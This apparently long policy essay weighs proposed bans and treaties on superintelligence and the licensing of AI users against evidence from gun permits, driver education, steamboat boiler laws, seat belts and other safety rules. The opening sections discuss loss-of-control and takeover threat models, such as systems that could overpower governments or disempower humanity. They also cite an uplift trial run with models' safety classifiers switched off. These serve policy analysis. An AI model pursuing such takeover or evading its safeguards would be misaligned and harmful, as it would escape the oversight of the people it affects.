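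*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, addresses the problem of foreign rivals by separating superintelligence from its precursors, such as chips and current AI models. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. Precursors have military, scientific and economic uses, so the United States would weaken itself if it restricted them alone. For precursors, they recommend agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, with mutual inspections and sanctions against countries that break the rules.

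ControlAI's British bill doesn't fully follow this advice, because it would restrict some precursors, including automated AI research, before any treaty existed. Britain could lose a leading developer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the bill would not punish work carried out wholly abroad.

Browne thinks a treaty is possible because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. This argument works only if governments agree that they could not control it. Suppose a government values sole control of a superintelligence at 1 and losing control of it at −10. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of keeping control, building one is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above about 91%. A government with a lower estimate would prefer that nobody built one, but it might still join the race if it expected a rival to build one anyway. For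 a treaty to work, governments therefore have to be convinced of the danger and of each other's compliance.

The Soviet germ programme shows how badly a treaty can fail without inspections. Large stocks of AI chips should be easier to find than a few vials of bacteria, although hidden training is hard to detect. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This plan at least allows for China refusing, but the United States would have given up some of its lead by then.

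### Defining something that does not exist yet

A criminal law has to specify what people may not do, and even a ban on a familiar object can fail to cover what it was meant to cover. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people using rifles fitted with bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to make it fire very rapidly. The government later classed bump stocks as machine guns, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they did not meet the legal definition, because the trigger still moved for each shot.

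A superintelligence is harder to define because nobody has seen one. The Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition might already include models on sale, which beat most people at many kinds of mathematics and programming. If so, the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of those models. The bill also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what its supporters fear.

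The British bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Current models probably fall outside this definition, but an examiner can't safely test whether a model could do these things by letting it try.

Prohibitionists argue that the law should stop developers well before they reach superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would forbid activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The British bill lists four skills as warning signs: cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving these skills, for instance by filtering training data. The bill would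 also ban AI systems from doing substantial AI research unless a person approves their goals and methods before each important stage.

A ban with a wide safety margin also prohibits useful work. Under the British bill, a company that deliberately trained a model to break into networks without human direction could be committing a crime that carries a life sentence, even if it meant to sell the model only to security teams. An intention to produce benefits is no defence under the bill.

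Readers of *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, raised a similar problem with its rule against AI improving AI. One thought the rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to help. *A Narrow Path* replied that the rule would apply only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not to software that people write. The reader pointed out that this still seemed to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

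Licensing also faces the problem of measurement. In a critique of OpenAI's June proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or AI systems that improve themselves. But a licensing agency can refuse an application because it has doubts, and can change its criteria as the science improves, whereas a criminal court needs a clearer rule before it sends someone to prison. The British bill does include one power that is more flexible. A minister could order a developer to stop for up to six months if its model's warning skills approached a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no rule.

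## Does licensing people reduce harm? Evidence from guns and driving

Proposals to vet or license AI users assume that checking or training people before they get something dangerous prevents harm. American gun laws provide the most evidence about checks, because states have adopted and repealed these laws at different times. Driving provides better evidence about training, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to courses.

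### How a handgun permit works

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers in the United States to run a background check at the point of sale, which usually takes minutes. It does not require one when a private owner sells a gun, although some states do. Under a permit-to-purchase law, the police make the check before the buyer goes to any seller. The details vary by state, but a buyer typically has to:

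1. apply to a state or local police agency, often in person
2. give fingerprints, which makes it harder to use a false identity
3. wait while the agency searches criminal and court records, which can take 30 days or more
4. complete a safety course, in some states
5. show the permit to the seller, who may not sell to anyone without one

Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 1995, requires buyers to take a safety course and pass a background check before they can get a permit, according to Connecticut Public's *New Analysis Attempts to Quantify Impact of Handgun Regulations in State* (2015). It also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21. Missouri's law, which the state repealed in 2007, required buyers to go to the county sheriff but not to take a course.

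A permit requirement could stop dangerous buyers more often than a check at the shop counter. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, points out that applicants usually have to deal with the police directly, which may deter somebody who plans to buy a gun for a friend with a criminal record. Permit checks also cover state databases, which show restraining orders and lesser offences such as stalking more reliably than the federal one.

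### A Connecticut without the law

Gun homicide fell across the United States in the late 1990s, so comparing Connecticut before and after 1995 would give its law too much credit. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The method builds an artificial comparison state out of real ones:

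1. Researchers collect homicide rates, and characteristics such as poverty, for many years before the law, both in Connecticut and in states without such a law.
2. A computer gives each of the other states a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The computer chooses them so that the weighted average matches Connecticut as closely as possible before the law.
3. Researchers keep the weights fixed and calculate the average for the years after the law.
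4. The gap between the real Connecticut and the synthetic one is the estimated effect.

The estimated effect in a given year is *Y* − (*w*₁*Y*₁ + *w*₂*Y*₂ + …), where *Y* is Connecticut's homicide rate, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the rates in the other states, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their weights. In an invented example with two comparison states, weighted 70% and 30%, whose rates after the law are 4 and 8 per 100,000 people, the synthetic rate is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8, or 5.2. If Connecticut's real rate were 3.9, it would be 25% lower than the synthetic rate.

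Researchers judge whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison state, as if it had passed the law in the same year. Rudolph and colleagues had 39 comparison states. If the law had no effect, Connecticut's gap would still have a one in 40 chance of being the largest, so this test cannot give the near-certainty of a large drug trial.

Rudolph and colleagues estimated that firearm homicide was 40% lower over the law's first ten years than it would have been without it, a difference that the magazine Governing puts at 296 deaths. The researchers found no evidence that homicides by other means fell. This supports the view that the law caused the drop, because a general decline in violence should have reduced stabbings too.

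The estimate depends heavily on Rhode Island, a small neighbour. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, objected that the synthetic Connecticut was mostly Rhode Island, which had an odd spike in crime. In the invented case above, a temporary rise from 4 to 5 in the state with 70% of the weight would increase the apparent effect from 25% to 34%, even if nothing changed in the state with the law. A computer calculates the weights, so John Lott, an economist and gun rights activist, was not quite fair when he accused the researchers of cherry-picking their comparison states. But the researchers do decide which characteristics to match and which year to stop at.

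*Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and estimated a 28% fall in firearm homicide, smaller than the earlier estimate but still large.

### What happened when Missouri repealed its permit

Missouri, by contrast, repealed its handgun licensing law. In 2014 Daniel Webster, Cassandra Crifasi and Jon Vernick compared the state's homicide rates with those elsewhere, allowing for changes in unemployment, poverty, policing and imprisonment. They found that firearm homicides rose by about a quarter after the repeal, while other homicides did not change.

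Crifasi and colleagues (2015) studied suicide in both states in *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri*. Suicidal thoughts often pass, so delaying access to a gun could save the life of someone who never applies for one again. The table shows the main estimates.

| Study | Change in the law | Data to | Firearm homicide | Firearm suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
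| Rudolph and colleagues | Connecticut adopts permits | 2005 | 40% lower | – |
| Crifasi and colleagues | Connecticut adopts permits | 2012 | – | 15% lower |
| McCourt and colleagues | Connecticut adopts permits | 2017 | 28% lower | 23% to 41% lower |
| Webster and colleagues | Missouri repeals permits | 2010 | About a quarter higher | – |
| Crifasi and colleagues | Missouri repeals permits | 2012 | – | 16% higher |
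| McCourt and colleagues | Missouri repeals permits | 2017 | 47% higher | 24% higher |

The 47% figure probably overstates the law's effect. McCourt and colleagues also estimated that homicides without a gun rose by 18% in Missouri, and it is hard to see how easier access to handguns would cause that. Something else was probably making the state more violent. If it raised both kinds of homicide by 18%, the repeal would account for an increase of about 25%, since 1.47 divided by 1.18 is roughly 1.25. This rough correction brings the estimate close to Webster's.

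A more careful analysis gives a similar answer. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, worried that a national shock such as a recession might affect violent states more than peaceful ones. They therefore compared Missouri with two groups of states, one with lower homicide rates and one with higher rates. If the shock hits more violent states harder, one comparison will overstate the effect and the other will understate it, so the true effect should lie between the two estimates. They estimated that homicides rose by 17% to 27%, or 11% to 35% after allowing for chance. In a state of about six million people, the narrower range means roughly 54 to 78 extra deaths a year.

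Other legal changes make the effect of licensing harder to isolate in both states. Missouri widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in the same year as the repeal. In 1999, Connecticut began letting police seize guns from people who posed a danger, so estimates for later years may capture the effects of both laws. Webster is also an author of every study in the table and of the analysis with two comparison groups, so these studies count for less than the same number of independent studies would, though that is no reason to dismiss them.

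In *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 synthetic control studies of gun laws and called the evidence for permits "compelling". But all the permit studies they found covered Connecticut or Missouri. They also noted that a second statistical method did not reproduce the rise in Missouri's suicides.

### Checks without a permit

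Extending background checks to private sales without requiring a permit has had much less encouraging results. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent change in deaths after Maryland and Pennsylvania did this. Other researchers found no clear effect when California adopted such checks or when Indiana and Tennessee repealed them.

Siegel compared two kinds of gun law across 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Requiring a permit for every gun was associated with 18% less firearm homicide (margin of error 2% to 32%). Requiring background checks on all sales, but no permit, was associated with a 4% increase that could easily be due to chance. Neither law was clearly associated with a change in homicides that didn't involve guns.

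This does not prove that permits work and seller checks don't. Only seven of the 48 states required a permit for all guns. By Siegel's count, each of those seven had at least 39 gun laws in 2022, compared with only two of the other 41 states. Siegel adjusted for three of these other laws but could not adjust for all of them. Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of one gun policy when states adopt several. States where homicide was already low or falling may also be more willing to pass a permit law.

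The disappointing results for seller checks may be due to weak enforcement. A law that makes private sellers run checks should increase the number of checks, but Degli Esposti and colleagues report that this happened only in Delaware and Oregon, not in Washington or Colorado. Gun owners in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the law. A permit depends less on the cooperation of private sellers, although it can't stop one who is willing to sell illegally.

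Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence on permit laws is. RAND (2026), a research organisation that has reviewed American gun policy for ten years, covered 207 studies in its latest edition and reported more confidence that permit laws may reduce homicide. It still rates that evidence "limited", the lowest of its three grades for evidence of an effect, according to We Are The Mighty. It rates the evidence for background checks "moderate", mainly because of studies of checks by dealers, and the evidence for laws on keeping guns away from children "supportive", the top grade. By contrast, County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* rates the evidence that permits reduce gun deaths "strong".

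RAND's caution seems closer to right, because most of the best evidence comes from two states. Most of the studies do find effects in the same direction, and an effect of around a fifth on firearm homicide is plausible.

### What happened when researchers trained drivers at random

In the late 1970s, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, began a trial of driver education that randomly assigned about 16,000 high school students to three groups. The first group took an intensive course of at least 70 hours, with classroom lessons, a simulator, an off-road practice area and driving on public roads. The second took a much shorter course that taught little more than what students needed to pass the driving test. The third got no driver education at school and had to learn from their parents or a private instructor.

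The intensive course at first seemed to help, because students who had taken it and got a licence had fewer crashes in their first six months of driving. But this advantage soon disappeared, and comparing only licensed students ignored the fact that the course led students to get their licences sooner. Adrian Lund, Allan Williams and Paul Zador reanalysed the trial in 1986, counting every student, licensed or not. They found that students assigned to the intensive course were more likely to crash than those assigned to no course, because more of them were driving.

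In a 2001 review for the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan combined the results for the two courses. They found that 87% of the trained students got a licence, compared with 84% of the other students. The trained students were 3% more likely to crash, with a margin of error from 2% less likely to 8% more likely. The trial therefore gives no reason to believe that the courses prevented crashes, and it was large enough to rule out a big benefit.

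Graduated licensing gives new drivers full driving rights in stages. A learner first drives only with a supervising adult. After passing a test, the new driver may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. These limits end after some months or at a certain age, often 18.

Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall studied fatal crashes in every American state between 1986 and 2007. They compared strong programmes, which limited both night driving and passengers, with no programme at all:

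| Driver's age | Fatal crash rate under a strong programme |
|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower, but possibly chance |
| 18 | 12% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher, but possibly chance |

Across all four ages, the rate was 3% lower, a difference that could also have been due to chance. Graduated licensing was associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers since the first programme began in 1996, but with 1,086 more among 18-year-olds.

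Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions, and so started driving alone with less practice. Others may have gone through the programme but learned little about driving at night or with friends, because the law kept them from doing it. Masten and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Either way, a study that looked only at 16-year-olds would have made the policy seem far more successful than it was.

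### Which part of a licence prevents harm?

Licensing can screen out dangerous people and make applicants train, wait or practise under supervision. Most licensing laws combine several of these measures, so the effect of a whole law does not show which part is worth copying.

Some of the clearest evidence is for delaying purchases. Some states make handgun buyers wait a few days without requiring a permit. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated that these waiting periods reduced gun homicide by about 17%, close to Siegel's figure for permits. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. Much of the effect of permits could therefore come from the wait. That would make permits a poor model for vetting hackers, because a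 delay helps most when someone is acting on impulse, while a criminal planning to break into a bank's network can wait three weeks.

The effect of screening is harder to isolate because a permit almost always involves both a check and a wait. The dealer studies suggest that even a quick check can help. Missouri's experience is also consistent with this, since its permit involved a check by the sheriff.

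The case for training is weak. RAND rated the evidence on gun safety courses inconclusive. Missouri's permit law never required a course, so a loss of training can't explain the apparent harm from its repeal. DeKalb County's student drivers had far more instruction than the five to twelve hours that advocates of an "AI driver's licence" suggest.

Supervised practice looks more promising than lessons. In 1993 Sweden lowered the age for practising with an adult from 17½ to 16, but kept the licensing age at 18. Nils Petter Gregersen and colleagues found that learners who started early practised for almost 120 hours on average, compared with fewer than 50 for others, and had about 40% fewer crashes once licensed. But families chose whether to start early, so some of the difference is probably due to the kind of people who chose to. The nearest equivalent for AI is a period of restricted access,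 such as Anthropic's rule that a newly approved security firm may at first test only its own systems.

### People who find another way

A licence requirement can't stop people who get a dangerous product illegally. Suppose there would be 100 misuses of the product without licensing, 60 of them by people who got it legally. If licensing blocks 24 of those 60 people (40%), and 6 of the 24 (a quarter) get the product another way, it prevents 18 of the 100 misuses.

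These numbers are invented, but the calculation is general. If *N* is the number of misuses, *c* the share that pass through the legal channel, *s* the share of those that the licence stops, and *r* the share of people stopped who find another route, the licence prevents *N* × *c* × *s* × (1 − *r*) misuses. In this example, even perfect screening would prevent only 45, because 40 never pass through the legal channel and 15 of the people stopped would find another route.

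In a 2016 federal survey of American prisoners who had a gun during their offence, only about 10% had got it from a shop or other retail source. If *c* is 10% and the other numbers stay the same, a licence prevents 3 misuses out of 100, far fewer than the studies of Connecticut and Missouri suggest.

Guns on the illegal market were usually bought legally first, so permits could still have a larger effect if they reduce that supply. Police records from Missouri fit this explanation. After Missouri repealed its permit law, the share of crime guns bought within the state rose by about 5 percentage points, and the share that police recovered within a year of purchase rose by about 10 points. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) also found fewer gun deaths in states whose neighbours required permits, as one would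 expect if traffickers carry guns across state lines.

The calculation assumes that no lives are saved among people who switch to another method, which can be too pessimistic. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* gives a fatality rate of about 90% for suicide attempts with a gun and 53% for hanging. At those rates, if 100 people attempted suicide by hanging instead of with a gun, about 37 fewer would die.

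But the benefit of gun licensing can also disappear if people switch to other methods. New York has required a permit for small handguns since the Sullivan Act of 1911. The law reduced firearm suicides by 35%, but there is no evidence that total suicides or homicides fell.

### Applying the calculation to AI users

For AI, the legal channel is a model that a company runs on its own computers, so the company can restrict how people use it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for hacking. If 100 people want to misuse AI and 60 of them go through such a company, then under the same assumptions its vetting would block 24. Six of those 24 would switch to a less careful company, a borrowed account or a model they can download, and the other 18 would be left without AI help.

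Vetting would deny the model to 18 people, but it would prevent fewer than 18 successful attacks, because some of them would fail even with the model and others would succeed using search engines and textbooks. If the model raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, vetting prevents between three and four successful attacks on average. If the model makes no difference to the chance of success, vetting prevents none, however accurate the checks are.

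Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured this difference for people with very little laboratory experience. They gave 153 participants eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous requests) switched off. Participants worked without human guidance and could read online forums but not post questions.

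The models made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably in growing cells. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A dramatic benefit to novices therefore seems unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a useful one, partly because so few people in either group finished.

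These results suggest that vetting beginners who wanted help with laboratory biology would have prevented little in mid-2025. They are much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who may fail for different reasons and could benefit more from expert advice at a difficult step. They also apply only to the models of that time. OpenAI's models went from failing the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test to passing it within one generation, so a finding that a model adds little can quickly go out of date. A government that wanted to base user vetting on evidence would have to repeat such trials as models improved, and each would take months.

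## Does required safety equipment reduce harm? Evidence from boilers, cars and guns

Safety equipment comes with the product, so it can protect careless users as well as careful ones, whereas a licence affects only the people who get one. Whether the equipment reduces harm depends on how well it works and how people behave once they have it. The United States has nearly two centuries of evidence on both, starting with steamboat boilers.

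### How Congress made boilers safer at the second attempt

A steamboat's boiler could burst if its iron was too weak for the steam pressure, or if the water ran low and the fire overheated the bare metal. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that crews kept up steam during stops so they could leave quickly. But the pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did.

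In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle blew up near Cincinnati, killing more than 150 people. That year Congress passed the first federal safety law, which required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. Congress did not tell inspectors what to check, only to inspect a boat "when called upon" and give the owner a certificate. Their only income was the $5 that the owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even an honest one was nearly useless, because an inspector can't tell by looking whether a boiler will hold its pressure.

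An owner who failed to produce a certificate could lose the boat's licence and have to pay a $500 penalty, according to a ruling in Federal Cases. These penalties did little good because certificates were easy to get. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* adds that the law provided almost no way to stop a boat that failed its inspection.

The 1838 Act was also meant to make liability more effective by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages, which is the judgment-proof problem in Shavell's model.

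A second Act, in 1852, changed both the equipment and the inspectors:

- Once a year, inspectors tested each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch.
- Boats had to carry safety valves, including one in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.
- Boilers needed an adequate water supply and iron plates stamped with their quality.
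- Engineers and pilots needed licences.
- The government paid the inspectors, who could order changes at any time.

The pressure test added the most to what an inspector could learn. The boiler was filled with cold water, so a weak one would leak or split much less violently than if it were full of steam. The U.S. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until it met the Act's requirements. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the new system, according to *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992). But Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported that the Act did not cover ferries, tugs, towing boats or steamers under 150 tons.

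Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers per mile travelled by a passenger or crew member. The table averages these rates over three periods.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | 9.3 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 | 28 |

Despite the drop after 1838, Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the first law once they allowed for the existing trend. Builders and crews had already been making boilers safer for years. The 1852 law does seem to have reduced explosions. The rate between 1853 and 1860 was about 63% lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

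The gap was 77% in 1853 and 42% in 1860, which suggests that the law partly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway. Some of the improvement also came from the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked and spread just before the law passed. The statistics don't show exactly when the change happened, since the researchers also found a significant drop when they pretended the law had started in 1854 or 1856.

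In 1853 an enthusiastic supporter of the law claimed, in a letter printed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. But Congress had passed the law after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the next year would probably have been better even without it. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the law.

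John Burke, a historian of technology, argued in 1966 that the explosions forced Americans to stop believing that owners' self-interest was enough to keep the public safe. Langlois and colleagues reply that unregulated steamboats were steadily becoming safer. These accounts can both be true, because travel on the western rivers more than tripled between 1838 and 1852. Newspapers could keep reporting terrible disasters even as each mile of travel became less dangerous. Safety had been improving slowly, and the second law seems to have sped up the improvement.

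Steamboats would still have been dangerous without boiler explosions. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 deaths, only 80 of them from explosions.

The government also backed a device that failed. The Evans safety guard used a metal alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot, which warned the engineer. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), the Treasury Department, which ran the inspection service, had put the guards on hundreds of boats by 1855 to protect against incompetent engineers. But the guards apparently worked badly, and engineers called them "intolerable nuisances" that took away control of their machinery. The engineers' resistance ended the guards' use by the early 1860s. The annual pressure test had the advantage of not interfering with engineers' work.

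### How NHTSA counts lives saved

Congress gave the federal government power over car design in 1966. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main features that became compulsory in the following years: seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels.

To estimate how many lives such features save, NHTSA first compares crashes in cars built just before and just after a model received each one. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, illustrates the next step with 1,000 drivers who would have died in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology:

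1. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduce the deaths by 12.1%, to 879.
2. Three-point seat belts reduce those by 42%, to 510.
3. Frontal airbags reduce those by 25.3%, to 381.

The agency knows only the last number, 381 deaths, because people who survive do not appear in its records of fatal crashes. It therefore starts there and removes the effect of each device in turn, newest first, until it gets back to 1,000. By this calculation, the three devices together saved 619 lives.

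Applying the method to the whole country gives an estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a later estimate of more than 860,000 lives saved between 1968 and 2019, with total benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion.

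*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the net benefits to the agency's requirements and the rest to equipment that makers supplied voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) points out that public crash-test ratings have also encouraged makers to exceed the legal minimum.

Equipment also does nothing if people don't use it. Annual lives saved stayed between about 4,000 and 4,800 from 1978 to 1984, although car makers had been fitting seat belts for years. The figure rose to 11,292 by 1988, as states began fining people who did not wear them. The biggest gain from seat belts thus came from requiring people to wear them.

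### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

NHTSA's method assumes that drivers would have had the same crashes without the equipment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman disputed this, arguing that a driver who feels safer may go faster or pay less attention, which economists call offsetting behaviour. He concluded that this had cancelled virtually all the benefit of the new standards. In his analysis, the standards saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

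It takes a lot of bad driving to cancel a good device. Suppose there are *N* crashes a year, with *d* deaths per crash. A device reduces deaths per crash by a share *e*, but riskier driving increases the number of crashes by a share *g*. Deaths change from *Nd* to *N*(1 + *g*) × *d*(1 − *e*). These are equal when

*g* = *e* / (1 − *e*).

If a device cuts deaths per crash by 40%, crashes must rise by 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%, to cancel the benefit. If it cuts them by only 5%, a rise of just over 5% is enough. Offsetting behaviour is therefore much more likely to cancel the benefit of a weak safety device than that of a strong one.

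Counting pedestrians lowers the break-even point because the device does not protect them. American roads killed about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people a year in the 1980s and 1990s. If a device cut occupants' deaths per crash by 40% and riskier driving raised crashes by the same proportion for both groups, total deaths would return to 40,000 when crashes had risen by about 54%, which would still require a very large change in how people drive.

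Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that the result rested on trends in published death figures, while several studies of crashes had found that belts and safer designs greatly reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes and linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. It also found fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

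Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no such effect.

### The test that separates drivers from pedestrians

A seat belt can help the person wearing it, but it can affect pedestrians only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers reckless, pedestrian deaths should rise as more drivers wear them. Cohen and Einav tested Peltzman's theory this way in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997.

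People are more likely to wear a seat belt when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts appear to cause deaths. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav looked at how belt use changed after states passed new laws. A law letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, known as primary enforcement, raised use by about 22 percentage points. A law letting them fine only drivers they had stopped for something else raised it by about 11 points.

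Higher seat belt use reduced deaths among people in vehicles and had no significant effect on deaths among other people. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 estimated by NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, while the effect of the weaker laws depended on the statistical method. Their main results again showed no rise in deaths outside the car. However, when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more such deaths after a state moved to primary enforcement, which is a reason not to rule out offsetting behaviour.

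Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are much more critical of the usual evidence. Crash records leave out people who avoided a crash, and people who wear belts may be more careful drivers. They say the resulting bias makes most research based on crash records useless for policy. They think state-level comparisons can avoid it but can answer fewer questions. They also cite their own earlier finding that drivers appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

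NHTSA's totals are therefore probably too high, but even half its estimate of the benefits since 1968 would be more than eight times the costs. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". He stands by the basic theory, but has never advised anyone not to wear a belt.

### Locks for convicted drunk drivers

Drivers have less opportunity to offset the effect of an alcohol ignition interlock. The driver has to blow into a tube, and the car won't start if the device detects too much alcohol. American courts and licensing agencies mostly impose interlocks on people convicted of drunk driving.

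In a randomised trial in Maryland, published in 1999, Kenneth Beck and colleagues studied 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offences. Assignment to an interlock programme cut the risk of another alcohol-related traffic violation in the first year by about 65%. The benefit largely disappeared once the restriction ended. Other studies have found the same pattern, so an interlock seems to prevent drunk driving while it is on the car but not to change the driver's habits.

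The effect on deaths is smaller, because most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent conviction. In 2016 Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe estimated that laws requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers reduced alcohol-related crash deaths by 15%. Emma McGinty and colleagues, using data from a longer period, estimated a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving drunk drivers. Offenders can also avoid the device by driving someone else's car or claiming not to own a car.

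### Devices that people refused

In the early 1970s NHTSA tried an ignition lock on drivers in general. Most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Roadside observers saw belts in use in about 59% of these cars, compared with 28% of the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a warning light. That was an unusually large improvement in safety behaviour, but drivers hated the lock, which could stop the car from starting if there was a dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat.

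Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, and federal law still forbids NHTSA to require such a lock. Ten years later, states began to pass the seat belt laws that Cohen and Einav studied, and drivers accepted a small risk of a fine more readily than they had accepted a car that would not start.

New Jersey's law on smart guns failed before it took effect. A smart gun fires only for an authorised user, recognised by a method such as a fingerprint or a radio signal from a watch. This could prevent a child or a thief from firing it, but not an owner from misusing it. Under the 2002 law, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling other handguns about three years after a smart one went on sale anywhere in the United States.

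New Jersey's law gave gun-rights supporters across the country a reason to keep the first smart gun off the market. In 2014 dealers in California and Maryland dropped plans to sell one, the Armatix iP1, after protests. The Maryland dealer said he had received death threats. Three years later, a hacker showed that cheap magnets could defeat the gun's lock. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the law with a milder one that requires dealers to stock at least one smart gun once a state commission approves a model. The original law was meant to spread the technology but helped to delay it, and simply requiring dealers to offer customers the choice might have worked better.

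Table saws are a more frustrating case, because an effective safety device exists. SawStop, invented in 1999, runs a small electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and triggers a brake that stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, usually leaving only a small cut. American hospitals treat about 30,000 injuries a year from contact with table-saw blades, including more than 4,000 amputations.

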